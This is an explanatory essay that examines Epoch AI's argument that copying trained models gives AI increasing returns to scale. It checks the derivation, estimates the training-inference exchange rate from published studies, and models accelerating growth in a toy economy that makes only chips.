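# "Train once, deploy many": Epoch AI's argument that copying trained models gives AI increasing returns

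## What the essay claims and how it derives increasing returns

*Train once, deploy many* (2025), a short essay by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, claims that doubling the computing power behind AI more than doubles what AI produces, because the extra chips can both run more copies of a model and train a better model to copy. Economists call this property increasing returns to scale. If this claim holds, an economy run by AI would tend to grow at an accelerating rate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the development of AI, published the essay on 7 March 2025. Both authors left Epoch that spring to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

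### Training, inference and returns to scale

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. It requires computing power at two stages, training and inference. During training, the developer runs the model over huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. Training compute (T) is the computation the developer uses to do this, once per model. During inference, someone gives the finished model a task, and chips compute an answer from the weights. Inference compute (I) is the computation used to run copies of the model. Both are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

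Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. According to Epoch AI's essay, developers commonly train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), while each running instance needs only a few dozen. If training takes 30,000 GPUs and each instance needs 30, the machines that trained the model can then run a thousand copies at once, each with the full benefit of the training. Training a surgeon, by contrast, takes many years and yields one surgeon, and the next one has to start from the beginning. A developer can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person, because the expense is spread across all the copies.

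*GATE* (2025), which describes a larger economic model that Epoch AI released in the same month, puts the same contrast in terms of costs. Training is a fixed cost, while inference is a recurring one because each use of the model takes more computation. Training produces the weights, which are non-rival, meaning that any number of machines can use them at once without using them up. In practice the two stages overlap, since developers keep adjusting models after release and sometimes deploy an intermediate version while training continues. The two costs still behave differently, and the argument depends only on that difference.

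Returns to scale describe what happens to output when every input grows in the same proportion. Returns are constant if doubling every input doubles output, and increasing if output more than doubles. The essay counts only two inputs, T and I, so doubling every input means doubling those two.

### What copying adds to the economics of ideas

Increasing returns are an old subject in economics, and the usual explanation for them has nothing to do with computers. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that earned Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, explains it with a laboratory that makes an antibiotic. To double production, build a second laboratory with the same equipment, the same rare ingredients and equally expert chemists. Nobody has to invent the antibiotic again, because the recipe is non-rival and both laboratories can follow it. So doubling the rival inputs,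 the things that only one laboratory can use at a time, is already enough to double output. Double the stock of useful knowledge as well and output more than doubles. With A for ideas and X for rival inputs:

F(A, 2X) = 2 · F(A, X)

F(2A, 2X) > 2 · F(A, X)

Erdil and Besiroglu model their argument about AI on Romer's argument about human economies, with training in place of research. In a human economy, doubling the people and capital doubles output with current technology, and doubling the researchers also speeds up the research that makes all those people and machines more productive.

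The human version of the effect is real but not huge, because ideas get harder to find. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), an earlier review of the case for very fast growth, cites an estimate for the US economy which implies that, in the long run, output per unit of input rises with research effort to the power of about 0.32. Doubling research effort would then eventually make productivity about 25% higher than without the doubling. If the rival inputs also doubled, output would be about 2.5 times as large, compared with twice as large under constant returns.

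In the essay's terms, people benefit only from innovation, while AI benefits from both innovation and replication. A second laboratory staffed by people is also a replica, but it needs its own chemists, each of whom has gone through the whole training, because a chemist can't work at two benches at once. Jones explicitly counts the chemists, and any costly training they need, among the rival inputs. With an AI chemist, the expertise becomes part of the recipe, so you can copy it for the price of the chips to run it on.

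An AI economy would still do ordinary research, so it would have both sources of increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that however compelling one finds increasing returns in human economies, one should find them "much more compelling" where AI workers dominate production. This ranking seems fair, provided that copies of a model add to output the way extra laboratories do. But it doesn't show how large the returns would be. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this is not obvious, and they need a formula to estimate it.

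### The two premises

The formula is a production function, f(T, I), which gives the output for each combination of training compute (T) and inference compute (I). Output can be anything that AI produces, such as lines of code of a certain quality or research into making better GPUs. Erdil and Besiroglu measure output by quantity, not monetary value, though they grant that a large increase in AI output could lower prices and reduce the gains.

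They then ask for two properties. The first is that, for a given model, output is proportional to inference compute:

f(T, I) = g(T) · I

In the formula, doubling the number of copies of the same model doubles the output. The factor g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute from a model that has had T units of training, and so far the formula does not restrict how g depends on T. Proportionality is easy to accept for a call centre, where every copy answers a different caller, but harder to accept for work in which a thousand copies may pursue the same idea.

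The second property is the training-inference tradeoff. For some constant c above zero, and for any factor x:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c)

A developer who cuts training compute by a factor of x can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x^c. A weaker model can often compensate by working longer, for instance by attempting a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Conversely, a developer who uses more training compute can get the same work done with less inference.

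The constant c is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If a developer has only a tenth of the training compute, matching the old output takes ten times the inference compute with c = 1, a hundred times with c = 2, and about three times with c = 0.5. A higher c therefore means that training compute is more valuable, because replacing it takes more inference compute. The essay puts c at around 1, "with substantial uncertainty", in line with the rough one-for-one rule in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*.

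### Deriving the formula

These two properties fix the form of f completely. The second holds for any x, so choose x = T:

f(T, I) = f(T/T, I · T^c) = f(1, I · T^c)

On the left is the real model. On the right is an imaginary one with a single unit of training compute, which compensates with far more inference. Apply the first property to this imaginary model:

f(1, I · T^c) = g(1) · I · T^c

Since g(1) is just a fixed number, what remains is

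f(T, I) ∝ I · T^c

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The unknown function g has turned out to be a power of T: each unit of inference compute becomes more productive as training compute grows, at a rate that c sets.

Now double both inputs. Inference contributes a factor of 2 and training a factor of 2^c:

(2I) · (2T)^c = 2^(1+c) · I · T^c

| Exchange rate c | Output after doubling both T and I |
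|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 4 times |
| 2 | 8 times |

The exponent of 0.32 for human research plays the same role as c, and it gave 2.5. So copying trained models has a slightly larger effect than ordinary research even at c = 0.5, and a much larger one at c = 1. The comparison is rough because the figure for human research describes a whole economy over the long run, while the figure for copying describes a single kind of AI work.

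A careful reader may balk at the step x = T. If the unit is one FLOP, the imaginary model has had one arithmetic operation of training. At c = 1, a system with 10^26 FLOP each of training and inference would have to match an untrained one that runs on 10^52 FLOP. No real tradeoff stretches that far, and Erdil and Besiroglu say themselves that it typically spans a few orders of magnitude. They give a second derivation that works with a limited range. For a single doubling, though, the repair is very simple. Start from a system with 2T and 2I, and use x = 2 instead of x = T:

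f(2T, 2I) = f(T, 2^(1+c) · I) = 2^(1+c) · f(T, I)

The first equality uses the tradeoff and the second uses proportionality. The result is the same, but it requires the tradeoff to hold only across a factor of two in training compute. The longer range is needed only for repeated doublings.

### The example of models A to D

Epoch AI's essay illustrates the result with four models, taking c = 1. Model A uses 10^26 FLOP each for training and inference. That amount of training compute is realistic for a leading developer, since Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Model A's output is set at 1, and the formula gives the outputs of the other three models relative to it.

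| Model | Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
| B | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 |

Model B is model A with twice as many copies running, so it does twice the work. Model C uses the same inference compute as A but twice the training compute. It also does twice the work, because the extra training doubles the work done per unit of inference compute. Model D makes both changes, so it does four times the work of A.

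The caption to the essay's chart describes D as producing four times the output of A "while only using 2x more training compute". That is true, but inference compute also doubles, so total compute rises from 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Twice the total compute therefore gives four times the output. This is still a striking result, since constant returns would only double output, but someone reading the caption quickly could think the gain takes less compute than it does. Adding training and inference compute together makes sense only over a fixed period, such as the time a model stays in service, because training happens once and inference continues for as long as people use the model.

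Splitting 3 × 10^26 FLOP evenly, with 1.5 × 10^26 each for training and inference, would give an output of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, more than either B or C. In general, the best share for training is c/(1+c), which follows from the rule Epoch AI derived in the earlier post on allocating compute. At c = 1 that is half, the split models A and D both use.

Any value of c above zero is enough for increasing returns, and the second premise assumes such a value. A larger c makes the effect stronger, but even with c = 0.1, far below the essay's guess, doubling everything would multiply output by 2.14. If c were 0, extra training would save no inference and the formula would give constant returns. The algebra is sound, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt that copies add up, or that more training keeps making each copy more productive.

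## How far training can replace inference

The second premise requires that extra training compute keep reducing inference compute at the same exchange rate, c, however large the training run becomes. Most of the evidence comes from techniques for shifting compute between training and inference, and several work very well at first and then much less well.

### Techniques and their exchange rates

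Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per token for each of its parameters, so a model half the size takes half as much compute to run. For a given amount of training compute, the best model comes from using about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, known as the Chinchilla rule. A developer can instead overtrain a smaller model, which means training it on far more text. Reaching the same quality this way takes more training compute, but the model then needs less compute for every token it handles. Pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, has a similar effect, as does distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one.

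Other techniques use more inference compute to reduce the training compute needed. A program that plays board games can use tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies instead of playing its neural network's first choice. A language model can attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt (repeated sampling), or write out intermediate steps before it answers (chain of thought).

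The essay's value for c is based on a 2023 survey of these techniques by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, also for Epoch AI. For each technique, they estimated the largest possible trade between training compute and inference compute, measuring both in orders of magnitude. Dividing the inference figure by the training figure gives c.

| Technique | Training span | Inference span | Implied c |
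|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 |

They gave no figures for chain of thought. As a rule of thumb, they said that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference and adds somewhat more than one to the other. In Epoch AI's 2024 post on allocating compute, Erdil simplified this by dropping the "somewhat more than", which gives c = 1.

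That rounding hides an asymmetry. "Somewhat more" means a c above 1 when a developer uses extra inference to save training, but below 1 when it uses extra training to save inference. The essay's argument depends on the second exchange, because its developer uses extra chips to train a better model. Overtraining is the plainest example and has the lowest c in the table, 0.6. At that value, doubling both inputs would triple output instead of quadrupling it.

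Dividing one end of a span by the other gives only an average, though, and the curve bends a lot in between. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) describes a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text gives the same quality and saves 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of the total. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, inference falls by 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, from 5.2 × 10^22 to 2.8 × 10^22. The smaller model must therefore take 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP more to train than the larger one, which takes roughly 4.8 × 10^22. So 15% more training compute reduces inference compute by 46%, and c over this stretch is about 4.5.

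No developer can sustain that rate. The Chinchilla balance uses the least training compute to reach a given quality, and training a slightly smaller model on more text takes almost no extra compute. Each further reduction in size takes more, until the model is too small to reach the target quality on any amount of text. The average of 0.6 covers a stretch where c is above 4 and another where it is close to zero.

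### What the spending split implies

The share c/(1+c) for training, used in the earlier example of models A to D, depends only on the exchange rate between training and inference near a developer's current position. Erdil illustrates it with c = 2 and a budget of 300 zettaFLOP (a zettaFLOP is 10^21 FLOP). If the budget is split evenly, with 150 for each stage, raising training by 0.1 orders of magnitude allows inference to fall by 0.2, which cuts the total compute for the same performance to about 283 zettaFLOP. From a split of 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step raises the total to about 315, and no other step brings it below 300, so two thirds is the right share for training.

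The rule can also be used to estimate c, since the ratio of training to inference compute should equal c if developers split their compute efficiently. Erdil starts from Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model took around 10 trillion tokens, each requiring about three times as much compute, so training and inference used similar amounts of compute and c would be close to 1. Toby Ord writes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that by October 2025 frontier developers were spending more on deploying their models than on training them, which would suggest a c somewhat below 1. This is weak evidence either way because, as Erdil notes, developers can't foresee demand, and compute bought later is cheaper.

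### Measurements on games and reasoning models

The cleanest direct measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex and varied how many positions each searched before moving, from 1 to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, every tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. That gives c = 1.18, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, as the premise requires. The tradeoff ended when a network searched only one position, the minimum possible.

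Three later estimates draw on Jones, on Villalobos and Atkinson, or on both, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) equates an order of magnitude of inference with 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, which makes c about 1.4. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) gives a range that corresponds to c between 1 and 2. His article on reinforcement learning equates 100 times the training with 1,000 times the inference, which makes c 1.5, though Jones's figure would give only about 225 times the inference.

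Newer data exist for reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written for a fellowship with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared groups of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens where the others needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. (A difference of 1.4 would be a factor of 25.)

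Even 1.16 is too high a value for c, because it is based on tokens rather than compute. Models with more training are usually larger and use more compute per token. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) point out in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that, under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger corresponds to 100 times the training compute. Ten times the training compute therefore means about 3.2 times the compute per token. This reduces the saving from a factor of 14.4 in tokens to 4.5 in compute, which gives a c of 0.66.

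The correction may be smaller for current models, many of which use only some of their parameters for each token. Ruiloba Portilla also compares two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The second took nine times as much training compute but uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the first, so each token takes only 1.4 times as much compute. With that ratio, the GPQA comparison would give a c of about 1. A range of 0.65 to 1 for c seems fair, but it is very uncertain. The training figures for most closed models are estimates, and models with more training also tend to be newer, so some of the saving probably comes from better methods.

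Sometimes a larger model is more accurate and also uses less compute per question. In *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered 21.5% of questions correctly and averaged 116,200 tokens per question. A much larger model from the same family, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, answered 67.5% correctly with 26,200 tokens. The small model therefore used more than twice the compute per question and got a third as many right. But using fewer tokens doesn't always save compute. *When2Think* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model reached higher accuracy on mathematics problems with fewer tokens than the 7-billion version. Each of the larger model's tokens takes 4.6 times as much compute, so it saves compute only if it uses less than about 22% as many tokens.

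The exchange rate also varies by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. A single c for all AI work is therefore an average over tasks, and it changes with the mix of work.

Techniques can also reinforce each other. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to 106 small models that could each make repeated attempts at a question. With a fixed inference budget, a smaller model gets more attempts, and the best design was far smaller and more heavily trained than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This supports Erdil's view that developers can combine techniques to extend the tradeoff, at least for models with fewer than a billion parameters. But one version of the formula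 adds together separate error terms for model size, amount of training text and number of attempts. Once the term for attempts is small, further attempts can't make up for poor training. Under this version, c is not constant, and training and inference substitute well for each other only in a middle range.

### When the extra capability comes from thinking longer

Reasoning models get their ability from a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. Ord estimated the returns to this stage from charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models. Ten times as much reinforcement learning gave about the same improvement as three times as much inference, so c for reinforcement learning is about 0.5.

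The figure needs converting because the essay's T covers all training compute, and reinforcement learning was at first a tiny part of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. That is 9% more training for a threefold saving in inference, so c is about 13. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and c drops to about 0.65. Overtraining followed the same pattern, with early savings in inference taking very little extra training compute and later ones taking much more.

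Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that his data are thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the charts and the slopes are based on a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study of smaller runs, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Both objections are fair, so 0.5 is a rough early figure.

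Ord's more important point is that a developer pays for training once, but pays for long chains of thought every time anyone uses the model. If a new capability takes 100 times the inference per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Much of the recent progress came from using more inference. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared an Anthropic reasoning model with the model he assumes it came from. Longer outputs accounted for 63%, 82% and 92% of the improvement on three benchmarks, and better answers at equal length accounted for the rest.

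The formula already accounts for inference compute, so none of this contradicts it. But it does narrow the essay's argument from "train once, deploy many", because only ability stored in the weights can be copied without repeating the computation that produced it. A developer who uses most new chips for longer thinking makes each copy more capable without increasing the number of copies.

Epoch AI responds that the burden fades, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the price. Users benefit, but we can't infer c from this fall, because it combines the effects of better hardware, better algorithms and distillation with those of any increase in training compute.

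### Diminishing returns to larger training runs

Gundlach and colleagues raise a different doubt, that large training runs buy less and less. They use a standard formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Raising C from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.06. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.04, and the one after that by 0.03. They conclude that models trained on modest budgets will end up close to the best ones.

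Shrinking gains in loss don't by themselves refute the second premise. The exchange rate compares two ways of reaching the same performance, so c can stay constant if extra inference also brings shrinking gains. Gundlach and colleagues in fact assume c = 1 when they extend their argument to inference. The essay's argument runs into difficulty when a cheap model already does a job well enough, because a slightly lower loss then saves no inference on that job, and output per unit of inference stops rising.

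The slowdown also has not appeared when predicted. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is progress per year, whereas the formula concerns progress per unit of compute, so better methods could have produced the acceleration even if the returns to compute alone are still diminishing.

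### The defence for a limited range

Erdil and Besiroglu's second derivation requires the tradeoff between training and inference to hold only while their ratio, T/I, stays between two constants, k1 and k2. A developer who doubles both training and inference leaves the ratio unchanged and can therefore stay within that range.

Take c = 1 and a band from 0.1 to 10, and start with 10^26 FLOP each of training and inference. The proof runs in three steps:

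1. Cut inference to 10^25. By proportionality, output falls to a tenth, and T/I is now 10, the top of the band.
2. Trade a factor of ten of training for a factor of ten of inference. Training is now 10^25 and inference 10^26, output hasn't changed, and T/I is 0.1, the bottom of the band.
3. Cut inference to 10^25 again. Output falls to a tenth once more.

Both inputs are now a tenth of what they were and output is a hundredth, so increasing both inputs tenfold would increase output 100-fold.

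The essay's general version contains a slip. It calls the factor in step 2 h and sets h = (k2/k1)^(1+c). In this example that is 100², or 10,000, and trading such a factor would push T/I down to 10^(−7), a million times below the band. The trade divides T/I by h^(1+c), so staying inside requires

h ≤ (k2/k1)^(1/(1+c))

which gives the 10 used above. It looks as though the exponent got turned upside down. The conclusion survives, because the proof works for any h up to this limit and a developer can repeat the steps.

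There is a shorter route, and it shows that the band was never the real issue. The first premise gives f(T, I) = g(T) · I. Put that into the tradeoff:

g(T) · I = g(T/x) · x^c · I

Inference cancels, leaving

g(T) = x^c · g(T/x)

When output is proportional to inference, the second premise doesn't depend on the ratio T/I. It requires only that g, the output per unit of inference, grow in proportion to T^c as training compute increases. Even if the tradeoff works at every ratio in the band, the essay's argument fails if g stops rising beyond some amount of training.

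### Where the saving runs out

Training can replace inference only up to a point. Erdil and Besiroglu concede in Epoch AI's essay that any product requires some minimum amount of computation, such as about 1 FLOP for an original token. Endless increasing returns would eventually push the computation below that minimum. They therefore cap T at a level that depends on the product, beyond which more training brings no meaningful improvement, and claim increasing returns only for "some number of doublings".

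Suppose a task now takes m times the minimum inference it could need. Each doubling of training divides the inference required by 2^c, so inference reaches that minimum after log2(m)/c doublings. With m = 1,000 and c = 1, that is about ten doublings. A higher c gives stronger returns, but inference reaches the minimum sooner, after about five doublings at c = 2 compared with twenty at c = 0.5.

A floor of 1 FLOP per token is very generous. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token spends about 2 × 10^11 FLOP on each, which would leave room for 37 doublings at c = 1. Practical floors are much higher. In Hex, cutting the search from 512 positions to one exhausts the tradeoff in fewer than eight doublings of training. For language models, Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't have strong general abilities, however well a developer distils it. Ruiloba Portilla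 cites an estimate that overtraining stops working at around 30% of the Chinchilla size, and finds that model size relative to Chinchilla has been falling by about 42% a year. At that pace, a developer who started at the Chinchilla size would reach the limit in a little over two years.

Training can replace more inference on harder tasks. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens, so a weakly trained model can't reach some results however many tokens it uses, and only more training can help. The cap on T is therefore low for routine jobs and higher for difficult ones. The growth argument depends on the cap for designing and making computer chips, which Erdil and Besiroglu do not estimate.

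## From increasing returns to accelerating growth

Chips matter more to this argument than any other product because AI runs on them. If AI doubles its output of chips, more chips are available to train and run AI, so chip output rises again. Doubling its output of insurance reports has no such effect, because the next report takes just as much computing power as the last.

### An economy that makes only chips

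Epoch AI's essay turns this loop into a toy economy. AI does all the work, and chips are both the only product and the only capital. K is the stock, meaning the number of chips in existence. A fixed fraction q of the stock does training and the rest does inference:

dK/dt = (1 − q) · K · T^c

dT/dt = q · K

The left side of the first equation is the number of new chips per unit of time. The right side is I · T^c again, with the chips assigned to inference, (1 − q) · K, in place of I. Every new chip adds to the stock, since nobody consumes anything and chips never wear out. In the second equation, training compute grows at the rate the training chips compute, so T is the total of all training so far, as if developers kept improving one model forever.

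Dividing the first equation by K gives the growth rate of the stock, (1 − q) · T^c, which depends on training alone. If T stayed constant, running more copies would make the stock grow exponentially, by the same percentage every year. Better training raises that percentage, so growth accelerates.

### The plotted case

Erdil and Besiroglu plot the stock for c = 1 and q = 1/2, with K and T both starting at 1. They leave out the solution, but it takes only a few lines. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dT = T, and therefore

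K = (T² + 1)/2

Substituting this into the second equation gives dT/dt = (T² + 1)/4, which has the solution

T = tan(t/4 + π/4)

When the angle reaches π/2, at t = π (about 3.14), the tangent goes to infinity, and so does K.

| Stock K | Time reached | Time since last doubling | Growth rate of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.65 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 0.43 | 1.94 |
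| 16 | 2.43 | 0.30 | 2.78 |

At the starting growth rate, every doubling would take 1.39 units of time. Here the fourth takes 0.30.

The unit of time is arbitrary. If the stock starts out growing at 10% a year, one unit is five years and the infinity comes after about 16 years. If it starts at 50% a year, the infinity comes after about three years. Neither is a forecast, because no economy can make infinitely many chips. Ord (2026) says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an infinity of this kind shows only that the model must stop matching reality at some earlier date.

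Ord also points out that these equations assume every improvement takes effect instantly, whereas a real feedback loop takes time because a model must be trained before anyone can use it. He proves that if this delay has any fixed minimum, growth can be faster than exponential but can never reach infinity in a finite time.

The delay keeps the stock finite, but growth is still too fast to be believable. Suppose the chip economy releases a new model only once per unit of time, and the growth rate stays fixed between releases. The stock is then about 16 at t = 3, compared with about 400 in the original version, but it reaches about 600 at t = 4 and about 6 × 10^21 at t = 5.

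### Does training double when the stock doubles?

The essay explains the acceleration informally by saying that every time K doubles, T doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c. With c = 1, the growth rate would then double from each row of the table to the next. Under the equations, it rises by smaller factors of 1.73, 1.53, 1.46 and 1.44, which approach √2, or about 1.41.

T grows more slowly than K because T is a running total, and each doubling of K takes less time than the one before, so the new chips have less time to add to T. If K grew at a steady rate, T would eventually double whenever K did. In the long run, K grows in proportion to T^(1+c), so each doubling of K multiplies T by 2^(1/(1+c)) and the growth rate by 2^(c/(1+c)). The growth rate therefore always less than doubles, however large c is. At c = 2, it is multiplied by 1.59, while the informal claim implies 4.

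Growth is still hyperbolic, so the essay's conclusion stands, but the acceleration is gentler than the explanation suggests.

The informal claim does fit a slightly different economy, in which developers train every model from scratch in a run of fixed length. T is then proportional to the current stock, and K reaches infinity at t = 2 from the same starting point. Epoch AI argues elsewhere that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, which is some reason to prefer this version. But it works only while the stock changes little during a run. Once the stock multiplies many times within nine months, nearly all the training ever done falls within the latest run, and the running total is again the right measure. *GATE*, Epoch AI's larger economic model, also uses a running total, on the grounds that the most recent additions dominate when training budgets grow quickly.

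### Relaxing the assumptions

The least realistic assumption may be that twice as many copies make twice as many chips. Suppose instead that chip output rises as K^a · T^c, where a can be less than 1. If K and T both grew at a steady rate g, chip output would grow at (a + c) · g. If a + c is above 1, output grows faster than the stock, so growth can't stay steady and accelerates towards infinity. If a + c is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows down.

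This is also the condition for increasing returns, since doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^(a+c). Increasing returns lead to accelerating growth here because the economy can make more of every input.

At c = 1, any a above zero meets the condition. At c = 0.65, the low end of the range that the data on reasoning models suggest, a must exceed 0.35, so doubling the number of copies only has to raise output by more than about 27%. Growth can therefore accelerate even if the premise that copies add up is far from true, as long as c stays high enough as training grows.

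*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more training compute. In its model, inference chips speed up AI research but don't add directly to output. Leaving aside the role of data, the loop then sustains acceleration by itself only if 1% more training compute raises output by more than 1%. This is the essay's condition with a = 0, where c alone has to exceed 1. The essay's condition is much easier to meet because running more copies also raises output.

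They also estimate that AI's feedback into AI research is still too weak to sustain acceleration. For that, a one-unit gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15%, and they roughly estimate that it raises it by 9%. But this calculation leaves out the loop through economic output, which they expect to be slower, so it doesn't test the chip economy.

Reinvesting only part of the output delays the infinity but doesn't prevent it. If the plotted economy adds a fifth of its new chips to the stock and consumes the rest, the infinity moves from t = 3.1 to t = 8.3.

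Depreciation can do more damage. Let a fraction δ of the chips wear out per unit of time:

dK/dt = K · (T/2 − δ)

The stock grows from the start if δ is below 0.5, the initial rate of production. If δ is higher, the stock shrinks at first, but the remaining chips keep adding to T, and a better-trained AI makes chips faster, so the stock can recover. At δ = 1, it falls to half its initial size at t = π, returns to its initial size at t = 2π and goes to infinity at t = 3π. The stock fails to recover only if δ is above (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.2, because the chips then run out first.

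I wouldn't put much weight on that recovery, because it assumes old training keeps its full value forever. In the version with fixed-length runs, T shrinks along with the stock, and an economy that starts with δ above 0.5 never recovers. Real depreciation rates matter more in that version.

With a ceiling on useful training, growth eventually stops accelerating and becomes ordinary exponential growth. If training beyond T = 10 brings no further improvement in making chips, the plotted economy reaches the ceiling at about t = 2.7, with a stock of about 50. The growth rate is then 5, ten times its starting value. It stays there, apart from a single doubling to 10 if the idle training chips move to inference.

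Even so, an economy can grow explosively without approaching infinity. Explosive growth usually means about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year. With q fixed, the growth rate rises in proportion to T^c, so a tenfold acceleration takes ten times the training compute at c = 1, or about 35 times at c = 0.65. In both cases, the copying effect can't produce that acceleration by itself unless the inference AI needs to make one chip falls to a tenth of its starting level.

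### The older argument from research

Erdil and Besiroglu had already argued for explosive growth in their 2023 review, without relying on the training-inference tradeoff. They start from the premise that labour is the one major input an economy can't increase by investing. A factory owner can use profits to buy more machines, but not to increase the economy's supply of workers.

In the distant past, food limited population, so more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The review's preferred theory predicts accelerating growth under those conditions. As countries grew rich, population growth slowed, and so did this feedback. AI workers would restore it because an economy can use its output to build more of them, which would make labour what economists call "accumulable".

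The review writes output as

Y = A · K^β

Here A is the level of technology, K now stands for everything the economy can accumulate, including AI workers, and β is the returns to scale on those inputs. Technology grows according to

(1/A) · dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) · R^λ

where R is spending on research. The exponent φ measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to spending. Growth is hyperbolic if

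λ/φ + β > 1

For the US economy, λ/φ is about 0.32, the figure used earlier to measure the returns to human research. So β has to exceed 0.68.

Elsewhere, the review gives labour an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3. If only capital can accumulate, β is 0.3 and the sum is 0.62, which is too low for growth to accelerate. Once AI workers can accumulate too, β rises to 1 and the sum to 1.32. On these numbers, that change is enough to turn slowing growth into explosive growth, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

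A second argument in the review needs no increasing returns at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, an economy can add them so quickly that output grows by 30% a year at a constant rate. With s as the share of output that the economy saves, the hardware for one AI worker must cost no more than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. The hardware and energy for that much computation cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, which makes a saving rate of 20% enough for explosive growth. If a brain's work takes ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though hardware gets cheaper over time.

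### What copying adds

The 2023 review mentions that a developer can train a model once and deploy it many times, but only as a reason why AI workers might cost less than this estimate. The 2025 essay treats the same fact as a separate cause of acceleration.

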